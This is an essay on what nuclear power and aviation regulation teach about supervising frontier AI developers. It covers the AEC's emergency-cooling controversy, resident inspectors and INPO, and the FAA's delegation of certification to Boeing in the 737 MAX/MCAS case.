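Most of the delegation models start with a regulator that knows less than the company, but in American nuclear power the regulator knew more at first. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a near-monopoly of the technology and put it under a five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which took over the wartime bomb programme. Companies could not build commercial reactors and saw little of the data. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes congressional hearings in 1953 at which industry spokesmen complained that this secrecy was holding them back.

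A second act, passed in 1954, opened the field to private firms. It required the commission to promote the new industry and protect the public from its hazards, while continuing to make weapons. From 1955 the commission offered to do research for utilities in its national laboratories, subsidised some of the utilities' own research, and waived for seven years its charges for lending them nuclear fuel. Companies learned much of what they needed to build a reactor from the commission, which would also decide whether to license it.

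The government owned the knowledge and directed the research, but few of its experts were civil servants. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) reports that in 1969 about 7,200 people worked directly for the commission and about 125,000 for its contractors. Universities ran some of the laboratories, but General Electric, which became a leading seller of reactors, had run the commission's Hanford works.

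### Experts without a rulebook

The commission's staff soon drafted rules on radiation doses, the handling of nuclear materials and the qualifications of reactor operators. But instead of writing detailed design rules at once, the commission judged each design case by case, because companies were proposing several types of reactor and nobody had much experience of running them. Its specialists didn't yet know, for example, how well steel would last under stress and radiation inside a reactor.

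A utility submitted a safety analysis, which was reviewed by the staff and by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts. The commissioners then decided whether to grant a construction permit. The permit required only "reasonable assurance" of safety, and some technical questions could wait until the utility applied to operate the plant. In 1956 the panel's chairman told Congress that deciding whether the hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment". He was treating a decision about acceptable risk as a technical one, much as Schmidt does with "reasonable boundaries".

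Despite its knowledge, the commission did little to impose safety standards in these years and often gave way to manufacturers, according to Hamblin (2023) in *Thomas R. Wellock. Safe Enough?*, a review of a history of reactor risk. In 1956 it let a group of utilities build an advanced reactor, named after Enrico Fermi, on the shore of Lake Erie, although the advisory committee had grave reservations. Part of the fuel melted ten years later. According to Walker, two pieces of zirconium had come loose and blocked the coolant. The builders had added them to limit the damage from a meltdown but left them off the construction drawings, so a reviewer working from the drawings could not have known about them.

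In the delegation models, the regulator wants what the public wants. The AEC also wanted nuclear power to succeed, and one of its commissioners worried in 1955 that the technology would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". Its own interests therefore diverged from the public's, and more expertise could not have changed that.

### A boom that outran the staff

Utilities' reactor orders rose from 4 in 1965 to 31 in 1967. The new designs reached 800 to 1,000 megawatts, while operating experience was limited to units of about 200 megawatts or less. Between 1965 and 1970 the regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent and its caseload by about 600 percent, so the load on each person at least quadrupled. The average review of a construction permit lengthened from about a year to more than 18 months, and utilities complained bitterly. Although the government had entered the field first,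 its reviewers had fallen behind within about fifteen years.

Larger reactors created a new danger. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because radioactive decay continues in the fuel. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency core cooling system has to flood the core before the fuel melts. Specialists were confident that a small plant's containment building would hold even if the core melted. They lost that confidence as plants grew, so public safety came to depend on an emergency system that nobody had tested under realistic conditions.

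After the advisory committee's warning in 1966, the commission set up a task force under William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Six of the other members came from industry and five from laboratories and institutes that the commission funded. In its 1967 report, the task force admitted that a melted core might breach containment but expressed confidence in the emergency systems. Ergen and a minority of members thought that many of the conclusions were judgements rather than facts. They considered publishing a dissent, then settled for changes to the text. The commission announced the report in a press release that disclosed none of the report's findings.

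Manufacturers knew their designs better than anyone and saw little need for more research. In February 1968 their representatives told regulators that they had enough information for current designs. But they mainly knew how the equipment was built and how it behaved in normal operation. Neither they nor the government had seen a large core lose its coolant, so the companies' familiarity with the plants was a poor guide to that risk.

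The commission nevertheless let its own safety research decline. It was eager to develop the breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses, and its spending on safety research for ordinary water-cooled reactors fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971. A test reactor in Idaho, which was to undergo a deliberate loss of coolant, fell years behind schedule. Budget officials asked why the commission needed safety research at all if it was already licensing plants as safe.

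### The core-cooling hearings

In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four small tests with an electrically heated core nine inches long, one-sixteenth the length of a real one. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90 percent of it flowed out through the same break without reaching the core. The tests showed that the methods for predicting how emergency cooling systems would perform had failed to account for something important. They did not prove that real systems would fail, because the apparatus differed from a power reactor in important ways. For example, it had only one cooling loop, while commercial plants had two to four, so the water had fewer routes to the core.

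Experiments at Oak Ridge added a second doubt. Reactor fuel sits in thin metal tubes, mostly zirconium, called cladding. Very hot cladding reacts with steam, which releases more heat and makes the metal brittle. If the tubes shatter, the core may collapse into a heap that water can't cool. Manufacturers said the cladding would survive up to 2,700°F (about 1,480°C). The Oak Ridge researchers found significant embrittlement after two minutes at 2,500°F and after 35 minutes at 1,950°F. They also found that the tubes could swell by more than 100 percent and obstruct the cooling water. Industry tests had put the limit on swelling at 60 percent.

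The commission tried to keep the news inside the agency and at first withheld it even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. An internal task force examined the computer programs that predicted how emergency cooling would perform. Most of its members thought existing designs were conservative, but others considered the programs unproven. Funding for supporting research was so short that eight of the twelve people doing it in Idaho were about to lose their jobs. The *Washington Post* broke the story on 26 May 1971.

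On 19 June the commission published interim criteria without waiting for the task force's final report. Cladding could not exceed 2,300°F in an accident, and designers had to assume that the emergency water injected in the first phase would be lost. Some plants would have to reduce power, including two reactors in Florida by an estimated 7 or 8 percent. The criteria were based on the government's own experiments, but Walker concludes that the commission acted so quickly mainly for political reasons. It faced congressional hearings three days later, and it wanted to reassure the boards that decided individual licences.

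The criteria didn't reassure everyone. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge, told the commission that his staff doubted the 2,300°F limit would always prevent embrittlement. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, publicly attacked the criteria. In December 1971 the board considering a licence for the Indian Point II plant, north of New York City, announced that it lacked enough information to grant one.

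The commission then held a general hearing on the rule to avoid having the same argument in every licensing case. The hearing took up 135 days between January 1972 and July 1973 and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. Disagreements that had stayed in internal letters and task-force meetings became public, and newspapers reported that the commission's own experts were divided over its criteria. The final rule, announced in December 1973, lowered the temperature limit to 2,200°F and limited how much of the cladding's thickness could oxidise. Walker and Wellock call the revisions small but important.

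Government specialists had found the problem, and their measurements contradicted the manufacturers' figures. A regulator that relied on company documents would probably have learned of neither result, because the companies had not run those tests. Yet the government had severely underfunded the research and kept its results quiet, and the specialists had the most influence once outsiders could question the AEC in public. Both historians worked for the agency that replaced the AEC, so they had little reason to protect the AEC's reputation, but their account draws on the AEC's own records.

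In 1974 Congress split the commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which began work in January 1975, inherited the regulatory staff but not the duty to promote nuclear power.

### Putting a number on safety

The AEC had also asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate how likely a severe accident was. In *Safe Enough?*, Wellock (2021) treats the effort to estimate this likelihood as central to the history of reactor regulation, and says some experts hoped to show that the odds of a major accident were a million to one.

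Rasmussen's Reactor Safety Study, released in October 1975, used fault trees. An analyst starts with a failure, such as no emergency water reaching the core, and works back through the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. The analyst then gives each smaller failure a probability and combines them. In an invented example, a plant has two backup pumps, and each fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail once in 10,000 attempts. But if the pumps share a cable route, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a fire has destroyed it when the pumps are needed, the chance of losing both rises to about 1 in 900, eleven times the estimate of an analyst who overlooked the shared route. In March 1975, a technician looking for air leaks with a candle had started a cable fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. It burned for more than seven hours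 and nearly disabled the safety equipment of one reactor.

The Reactor Safety Study concluded that the risks from nuclear power were very small compared with those from fires, dam failures or air crashes. Critics replied that it had missed many ways an accident could happen and that its data didn't support the comparisons in its summary. In January 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withdrew its full endorsement of that summary.

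Two months later, on 28 March, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water drained from the core. The emergency cooling system started as designed, but the operators, misled by unclear instruments, cut its flow to a trickle, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and less than 20 curies of radioactive iodine-131 escaped, out of 66 million in the reactor.

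The accident came from a minor mechanical fault that people made worse, but regulators and manufacturers had spent the previous decade arguing about the sudden rupture of a large pipe. The Reactor Safety Study had pointed to small leaks and human error as important causes of meltdown, yet the rules and the research still concentrated on large ruptures. Similar malfunctions had also occurred at other plants. Each utility knew about its own, but nobody had collected the reports and passed on the lesson, although the regulator could have known about all of them.

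### Inspectors who stay, and an industry that inspects itself

The NRC responded to the accident by tightening training and licensing for operators, creating an office to analyse reports from running plants, and adding resident inspectors so that every site had at least two. These inspectors work at a plant full time but answer to the NRC.

Resident inspectors can learn things that a company's required reports mostly leave out, since those reports cover what the company noticed and thought worth including. An inspector who is at the plant every day can watch a shift change, see which repairs managers keep postponing and ask an operator why an alarm is switched off. Some of what the inspector learns this way is tacit knowledge that the company doesn't have to write down. But two inspectors can't follow everything at a large plant, and long familiarity may make them too sympathetic to its staff.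 It's also hard to measure how much resident inspectors have improved safety, because the NRC changed so many other things at the same time.

The utilities responded in 1979 by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends teams, including staff borrowed from other utilities, to evaluate each plant, and it shares lessons from incidents. Working engineers bring recent experience that a government inspector may lack. The utilities also had a strong reason to police one another, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

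INPO is the most encouraging precedent for the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, but INPO works alongside a public regulator that can shut a plant. The planned body would reportedly have no government oversight. Most utilities in 1979 also had local monopolies, so they lost little by showing one another their methods, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their techniques.

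### Supervising AI developers

Resident inspection is one model for proposals to keep AI companies under continuous watch. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues for supervision, which combines strong powers to gather information with discretion to act on it. The law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepted supervision. Supervisors would receive regular reports, read internal documents, interview employees and observe meetings. They could start with informal advice, then delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

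Such supervision would cover risks that a check before release cannot. A developer may use a powerful model internally for months before the public hears of it, and Wills notes that supervisors could find out about such uses. Physical presence would matter less than at a power station, because an inspector would learn little from looking at an AI laboratory's computers. The more useful evidence would be the logs of what a model did, the tests that staff abandoned and the internal argument over whether to release the model.

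Wills lists nuclear power among the fields where supervision is well established and companies have more expertise than government. That fits the industry today better than the industry of 1954. He also sees supervision as a way for a government to build expertise over time, which matters when the government starts with little. McCarty's warning about agencies that learn only by watching the firm applies here. The AEC learned about emergency cooling by running experiments the manufacturers considered unnecessary. AI supervisors would likewise need the means to run their own tests.

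Wills acknowledges that supervisors may become too deferential to companies, especially when those companies can offer them much higher salaries, and that discretion can lead to arbitrary decisions. Access to company secrets would also make the supervisor a target for hackers. He thinks agencies can partly make up for lower pay by offering people real authority and the chance to serve the public.

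### Rules that were too strict, or aimed at the wrong thing

Defenders of developer-written standards could accept most of this history and still object, with a fair amount of evidence, that expert regulators wrote bad rules. In a 1994 report for the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, a consultant called the NRC's approach "negative and punitive" and said it diverted attention from the most important safety problems. The industry paid for that report, but the NRC's own chairman, Ivan Selin, accepted that the commission had probably added costs that safety did not justify. Some plants that already met a safety standard by their own method had to spend staff time switching to the NRC's preferred method.

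The emergency cooling rules turned out to be cautious as well. In late 1978 the Idaho test reactor finally began its nuclear experiments, and fuel temperatures stayed well below what the conservative calculations predicted. The experiments gave the NRC grounds to relax the rule, and in 1988 it began to accept more realistic calculations, provided that companies accounted for the uncertainty in them. The original caution was still defensible, since in 1973 nobody could show how large the safety margin was.

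The cost of building plants is harder to interpret. The Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts cost about $39 million for 175 megawatts, and its owners got a licence four years after applying for a permit. Seabrook in New Hampshire took 17 years and cost more than $6 billion for 1,150 megawatts, about 23 times as much per megawatt before adjusting for inflation. Walker and Wellock attribute the contrast to technological, administrative and political changes, so we can't use it to measure the cost of regulation.

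In the 1990s the NRC moved towards "risk-informed, performance-based" rules. These state the result a plant must achieve, leave more of the method to the operator, and use probability estimates to concentrate effort on the greatest dangers. Improved risk assessment had made this practical. An earlier NRC review had found that the true risk of a core melting could be ten times higher or lower than estimated. Even after adopting the new policy in 1995, the NRC did not rely on risk estimates alone. In 1997 it required an extra water-spray system in a new Westinghouse design, although the plant was safe enough without one according to the risk assessment.

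Expertise mattered least in deciding how much risk was acceptable. In 1990 the NRC proposed to exempt some materials from control if they exposed a person to no more than 1 millirem of radiation a year, a hundredth of the limit it was then setting for the public. It argued that this would free its staff to work on more serious hazards. The public, Congress and campaigners were furious, and the NRC deferred the policy. One can think the experts were right about the danger and still accept that they needed public consent to impose it.

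### The British alternative

Britain relies more on the operator to set out in writing how its site will be kept safe. A company needs a licence to run a nuclear site, and the licence requires it to produce a safety case. Specialists at the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the public regulator, assess that case and can withhold permission for the next stage of work. Published assessment principles guide their judgement but do not prescribe a design. The law requires the operator to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, so it must keep looking for improvements until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

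This is close to what Schuett and colleagues recommend for AI. In 1988 the British safety authorities also published figures for tolerable risk. They suggested that a member of the public should face at most a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of being killed by a large industrial plant, and that a chance of about 1 in a million a year was broadly acceptable. Operators don't choose such figures, though they do argue about how to meet them.

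Regulators of other hazardous industries have also moved away from prescriptive rules. Le Coze and Journé's *The Regulator–Regulatee Relationship in High-Hazard Industry Sectors* gives several reasons, including that the rules could not keep up with varied sites and changing technology, and that defining them so precisely exposed the state to liability. It also reports that consultants write many of the safety cases for hazardous plants in France. An inspector who doubts a safety case can demand a second expert opinion, but the operating company chooses and hires the expert. A regulator with its own specialists does not have to depend on a reviewer the company has chosen.

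The British arrangement therefore needs fewer rules than the American one, but it needs as much expertise and possibly more. British inspectors have to judge unfamiliar arguments on their merits, whereas American inspectors could often check a plant against a written requirement.

### Starting behind

The main weakness of the nuclear analogy is that the AEC had reactors, laboratories and classified data before any utility did, whereas an AI regulator begins with little of this. Schuett and colleagues assume that such a regulator would have limited expertise and access to information. A government can't simply recreate the conditions of 1954, when it controlled nuclear technology as a by-product of the weapons programme. The history therefore gives little support to the idea that a new AI agency could soon write detailed technical rules.

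The nuclear case still counts against premise 3 of the developers' argument, that outsiders cannot close the gap in time. By 1970 manufacturers were designing plants far larger than any the government had run, and the commission's reviewers were overwhelmed. Its researchers still found the weakness in emergency cooling, using a nine-inch model, because they chose to test an accident that the companies considered too unlikely to study. An outside tester who couldn't build a frontier AI model could look for neglected failures in the same way, if the developer were required to give access. How much such testing would help is uncertain, since AI models change much faster than reactors and a test may be out of date within months.

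The AEC's record also shows that expertise does little good if the regulator's aims are wrong. Le Coze and Journé make a similar point about the 2011 Fukushima accident, where they see a critical lack of independence between the Japanese state and private interests. A government that wants its AI companies to win an international race would be exposed to the same conflict as the AEC, which promoted nuclear power largely out of fear that the Soviet Union would get ahead.

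Even a regulator with a clear safety mandate can lose its independence. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, is based on the view that the NRC has been too averse to remote risks. It sets an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors and orders a wholesale revision of the regulations. The NRC must also reconsider its assumption that any dose of radiation carries some risk. The order calls for staff cuts, although the teams that license new reactors may grow. It also reduces the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which first pressed the AEC about melting cores, to the minimum the law requires.

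In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a commissioner and former chairman, before his term ended. Another commissioner, Annie Caputo, announced her resignation the following month, and several senior managers also left that year. Some of the order's complaints match what NRC officials conceded in the 1990s, and faster reviews need not be worse. But if applications increase while experienced reviewers leave, the NRC will face much the same staff shortage as the AEC did in the late 1960s, but with a fixed deadline for each decision.

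## Aircraft: delegating checks to the manufacturer's own engineers

The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), doesn't have enough specialists to check a new airliner by itself, so it relies on engineers employed by the manufacturers to review designs on its behalf. Congress first authorised this kind of arrangement in the 1920s. Flying has since become very safe, so people who want AI developers to write their own standards might take aviation as a model.

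The FAA, not the manufacturer, writes the standards for aircraft, in rules that cover everything from wing strength to how an engine must perform when it sucks in a bird. Most of what it delegates is the "finding of compliance", a formal judgement that a particular system meets a particular rule.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| What standard must an aircraft meet? | The FAA |
| How will the manufacturer show that a system meets it? | The manufacturer proposes a method, and the FAA or its delegates agree to it |
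| Does the system meet the standard? | The FAA, or company employees acting for it |
| Does the whole design meet the rules? (type certificate) | The FAA |
| Does this finished aircraft match the design, and is it safe to fly? (airworthiness certificate) | The FAA, or company employees acting for it |

For decades the FAA delegated checks to individual engineers, called Designated Engineering Representatives. They usually had 15 to 20 years' experience and worked on the aircraft they assessed. Manufacturers nominated most of them, but the FAA chose, trained and supervised them. In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which authorises a whole unit inside a company. Boeing's unit dates from 2009. In a press release, the FAA (2026) calls it "an independent group within the company that represents the FAA", but Boeing chose its members, and they reported first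 to Boeing managers.

Writing a standard and checking compliance also overlap more than the table suggests, because an engineer who decides how to test a system against a broad rule is partly deciding what the rule requires. In 1989 an internal review found that FAA staff had delegated practically all the certification work on the flight management system of a new Boeing 747, because they didn't know the system well enough to contribute to the test requirements. In the branches that dealt with advanced computer systems, the FAA delegated an estimated 75 to 95 percent of test plans.

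### Judging people instead of machines

Downer, a sociologist of technology, argues in *Watching the Watchmaker* (2009) that the FAA would depend on the manufacturers' engineers even if it had unlimited money. He published the final version of the paper as *Trust and technology* (2010).

He starts with the bird test, in which engineers run an engine at high speed and fire birds into it from a cannon. The birds have to hit the engine's most vulnerable point, which is the front edge of a fan blade on most modern engines but may be the blade's root or tip on some designs. A faster bird doesn't necessarily make the test harder. The FAA specifies 200 knots because it thinks the blade then takes the heaviest slice of bird at the worst angle. The pilots' association doubts this, and critics point out that airliners may fly at up to 250 knots at low altitude. Engineers, statisticians and ornithologists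 have to use judgement to settle such questions, which also arise for other settings, tests and components.

An aircraft could therefore pass every test and still be unsafe, because the tests may have measured the wrong things. Recognising this takes tacit knowledge, which engineers gain by designing aircraft and FAA staff mostly lack. The company's engineers have it, but they also have a conflict of interest. Downer concludes that the FAA assesses the engineers instead of the aircraft, which he calls "second-order" regulation. The agency tries to find out who is careful, who admits to doubts and who would give in to a manager.

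A second-order regulator still needs enough expertise to follow an argument between designers and recognise whose opinion the other designers respect, even if its staff couldn't design the system themselves. Constant contact with the representatives helps because the FAA hears gossip about which teams are struggling. In 1998 a National Research Council committee similarly recommended that the FAA examine the competence and integrity of design organisations instead of trying to find problems in specific designs.

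Downer's figures show that the FAA came to rely heavily on representatives. Between 1980 and 1992 the number of representatives under its two main branches rose by 330 percent, while its own certification staff grew by 31 percent. The number of representatives per staff member rose from about 3 to 11. In 1993 Congress's audit office concluded that representatives were doing 90 to 95 percent of all regulatory activity.

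It is less clear that the FAA had to delegate. It once identified 23 fields in which it needed an in-house specialist, but it got authority for only 11 posts and filled 8. A later audit of 90 certification engineers found that 43 percent had received little or no technical training directly relevant to certification. If the FAA had hired and trained more people, it might have delegated less. In nuclear power, government researchers found a weakness in emergency cooling that the manufacturers hadn't tested for. Downer could reply that those researchers had tacit knowledge of their own because their job was to run experiments, but that would be a reason for regulators to run experiments.

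If Downer is right, and the same is true of AI, a regulator might learn less from a developer's documents than from asking whether the people who test its models can delay a release, whether their pay depends on shipping on time, and whether they can call the regulator without their managers' permission. The regulator might also approve individual testers, as the FAA approved its representatives. The outside evaluators Amodei wants to work inside AI companies could pick up the same kind of gossip.

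Downer's argument supports the claim that outsiders know less and can't easily catch up. But it doesn't support letting the companies write the standards, because second-order regulation exists to deal with their conflict of interest. Second-order regulation may also be harder in AI. Colleagues can compare the reputation of an aircraft engineer with 20 years' experience with how the aircraft performed. Few people have tested frontier models for more than a few years, and there is much less of a record to compare their reputations with.

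Even in aviation, relying on respected insiders has a drawback. The FAA and the industry define a safe aircraft roughly as one that doesn't crash. Some campaigners want more protection for people in a crash, such as smoke hoods and rear-facing seats. Downer notes that the FAA finds it hard to argue for such measures under that definition. How much to spend on making crashes survivable is partly a question of acceptable risk, which aeronautical engineers have no special authority to answer.

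### The software on the 737 MAX

The FAA certified the first Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), it was the 12th derivative of the 737, a 1960s model. The size and position of its new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make it handle like earlier 737s. When the nose rose too high, MCAS automatically moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

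Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed turns. When flight tests showed that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to cover that case and let it move the stabiliser much further. The extended version relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors for measuring the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down, and if the pilots corrected this, it could push the nose down again a few seconds later. In its own review, the FAA (2022) lists as safety issues the reliance on a single sensor, the repeated commands and how far MCAS could move the stabiliser.

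On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed about 12 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, and killed 157. In both cases a faulty sensor reading had set off MCAS.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, examined how the FAA had certified the system. Boeing's analysis assumed that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds if MCAS activated by mistake, taking one second to notice and three to react. In that time MCAS, which moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, would move it just over one degree, which a pilot should be able to overcome. If the pilot took longer, MCAS could continue for about nine seconds and move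 the stabiliser 2.5 degrees before pausing.

The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. The review team found no studies that supported the figure. In NASA research, working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event, and some private pilots in FAA studies took minutes. The three-second reaction time dates from decades ago, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Manufacturers had to justify the time they assumed pilots would need to notice a fault only if it was shorter than one second. The public rule was badly out of date, which gives some support to worries about the pacing problem.

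Boeing's probability estimate was also questionable. For a failure as serious as an MCAS malfunction, Boeing had to show a probability of no more than 1 in 10 million. It multiplied the chance that the system would fail by 1 in 1,000, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be in a certain part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres. With that multiplier, a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing would pass (1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 10 million). The 1 in 1,000 figure came from guidance that, in the team's view, was meant for choosing flight tests, not for this kind of calculation.

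### What the FAA's engineers knew

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing made the findings it had kept for itself and supervised Boeing's ODA unit. It delegated a high percentage of the findings on the MAX, and more as the project went on, including the approval of MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the office probably had too few specialists on the project and that some of its engineers had limited experience of key technical aspects. Most aviation authorities use delegation, and the team said that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator is adequately involved.

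The FAA was not adequately involved with MCAS, partly because its staff never had a full picture of the system. Boeing's documents described MCAS in fragments that went to separate groups, and Boeing did not update some of the documents after it changed the design. The team believed that if FAA engineers had known the details, they would probably have demanded a special review, because MCAS used the stabiliser in a new way. The review would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise or lower the nose.

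MCAS was also removed from the draft manual for flight crews, so neither the FAA board that assessed pilot training nor the pilots fully understood the system.

PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) said the review found that Boeing had withheld key information. The review's own wording is milder. Its chairman asked whether "inadequate communications" had played a part, which leaves open whether anyone concealed anything deliberately.

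Congressional investigators, who had Boeing's internal documents, reached a harsher conclusion. In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency from its management and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA. They reported that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and considered the outcome catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but the investigators found no sign that anyone had told the agency. In 2013 Boeing staff recorded a concern that describing MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training, and decided to describe it outside the company as an addition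 to an existing system. In 2016 FAA officials agreed to a Boeing pilot's request to leave MCAS out of the manual, without knowing how much more powerful it had become.

In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training specialists about MCAS. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots of fraud, so the evidence against individuals is weaker than the evidence that the FAA's specialists lacked crucial facts.

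### Expertise, disclosure and incentives

A lack of expertise caused some of the problems. The FAA had very few specialists in how people interact with machines, and its guidance on reaction times was based on little evidence. Boeing lacked some of this expertise too. Its engineers knew their software better than anyone, but they misjudged how an ordinary crew would behave when several alarms sounded at once. Reactor manufacturers had a similar gap in their understanding of severe accidents.

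Tacit knowledge explains less of this case than Downer's argument might suggest. Anyone who knew that MCAS relied on one sensor, could act repeatedly and had become much more powerful could easily have asked what would happen if that sensor failed, even without 20 years at Boeing. The review team believed FAA staff would have caught the problem if they had known the details, which also suggests that disclosure mattered more than know-how. Hiring better engineers at the FAA would have helped less if Boeing had kept giving them incomplete information.

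Boeing's lack of disclosure had a commercial motive. The company had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training, and drawing attention to a new flight-control function made that requirement more likely. There were also signs of undue pressure on members of the ODA unit. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure among the House report's main themes, along with "conflicted representation", in which employees work for both the company and the FAA.

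Before the crashes, official inquiries had repeatedly played down this conflict, reasoning that manufacturers and the FAA both want safe aircraft because unsafe ones lose sales. Downer took this argument seriously. He cited the DC-10, whose accidents in the 1970s and 1980s damaged its reputation so badly that its maker, McDonnell Douglas, eventually had to merge with Boeing. But he also doubted that companies whose survival depended on a new model could keep commercial pressure out of their judgements about risk.

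The MAX crashes support his doubt. They cost Boeing more than $20 billion, far more than it could have saved by avoiding simulator training, so its long-term interests were close to the public's. But the people making daily decisions were thinking about deadlines and training costs, and they didn't believe they were risking a crash. Similarly, even if AI laboratories already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace, as Zuckerberg claims, those incentives may not guide the decisions their staff make in the month before a release.

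### What Congress and the FAA changed

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which keeps delegation but changes its conditions. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can alter an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots, including how that system might fail. For critical design features, the FAA can't delegate a finding of compliance until it has checked the assumptions about human behaviour. The FAA must also approve each member of a company's ODA unit and give them FAA advisers to consult. The Act makes it illegal for supervisors to harass or interfere with unit members.

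The approval of individuals fits Downer's account. If a regulator works by judging people, the ODA system weakened the regulator by letting the company choose those people. The new law gives part of that choice back to the FAA. But legal protection may not be enough to make employees speak up. In 2024, an expert panel that the act created reported that some Boeing employees still hesitated to raise safety concerns because they feared retaliation.

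The FAA also took back the final check on each new MAX and 787. It stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in November 2019 and for the 787 in February 2022, the latter because of production defects. This let the FAA see directly how well Boeing was building its aircraft, but it would not have prevented the MAX crashes, whose main cause was the design.

The View from the Wing blog post *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power* reports that FAA officials tried to return this authority in August 2023. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the officials had used no objective criteria and had based the decision on the 787 on only three inspections. In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers hadn't put back the bolts that held it. Downer argues in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future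 of Aviation Safety* that this failure is worrying because it was so ordinary. Most design failures in modern airliners involve something experts could hardly have foreseen, but any competent manufacturer should catch a missing bolt.

The second attempt was more systematic. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks. Over eight months, the FAA's findings about production quality were comparable in both sets of weeks, and on 20 July 2026 it returned the authority to issue certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft to Boeing. It had already renewed Boeing's ODA for three years in May 2025. The FAA says it will continue to inspect and audit the factories.

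Doing the same job as the delegate for a while and comparing the results is a sensible way to decide whether to trust it. An AI regulator could do something similar by repeating a sample of a developer's safety tests. But the comparison wasn't blind, and Boeing's staff had good reason to be careful while they were being assessed. The FAA will have to repeat the comparison occasionally to know whether the quality has lasted.

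The FAA still has few certification engineers. View from the Wing puts the number at roughly 400, with fewer than 100 assigned to Boeing in the past, compared with 40,000 to 45,000 engineers at Boeing. It takes this as a reason to delegate. The comparison exaggerates the problem, because checking a design takes far fewer people than producing one. Still, the Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended a staffing review to make sure that a lack of experienced engineers would never stop the FAA from keeping a decision rather than delegating it.

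### What made the safety record possible

A defender of delegation can point out that flying became very safe while the FAA was delegating most of its checking. In the five years before the review team wrote in 2019, there was about one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide. One passenger had died in a US airline accident in more than ten years.

This shows that extensive delegation is compatible with a high level of safety, but not that delegation caused it. The practice is almost as old as the industry, and there is no American system without delegation to compare it with. Of 120 major accidents between 1982 and 1991 whose causes investigators identified, only 12.5 percent came from a failure of the aircraft's design or systems, while nearly 72 percent came from human error. Much of the improvement in safety could therefore be due to other changes, such as better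 pilot training.

*The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) offers an explanation for the part that does depend on design. The FAA expects each critical system to run for more than a billion hours, on average, before it fails. Demonstrating this directly would require running one for over 114,000 years. Engineers instead test the parts and combine the results, much as the Reactor Safety Study did for nuclear plants. The method has the same weakness, because parts that seem independent may fail together. For example, birds fly in flocks, so hitting a flock may disable two engines at once.

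Downer concludes that no test or calculation can justify the confidence the FAA expresses in a new design. He thinks its predictions have usually been right because new airliners differ so little from old ones. Manufacturers put electronic flight controls and composite materials into airliners only after the armed forces had used them for decades. Identical aircraft fly millions of times, so rare faults eventually show up. Investigators then find the cause and engineers change the design. Pressure tests of the De Havilland Comet, for instance, missed a weakness at the corners of its square windows. Two Comets broke up in 1953 and 1954 after cracks formed there, which is why airliners now have rounded windows.

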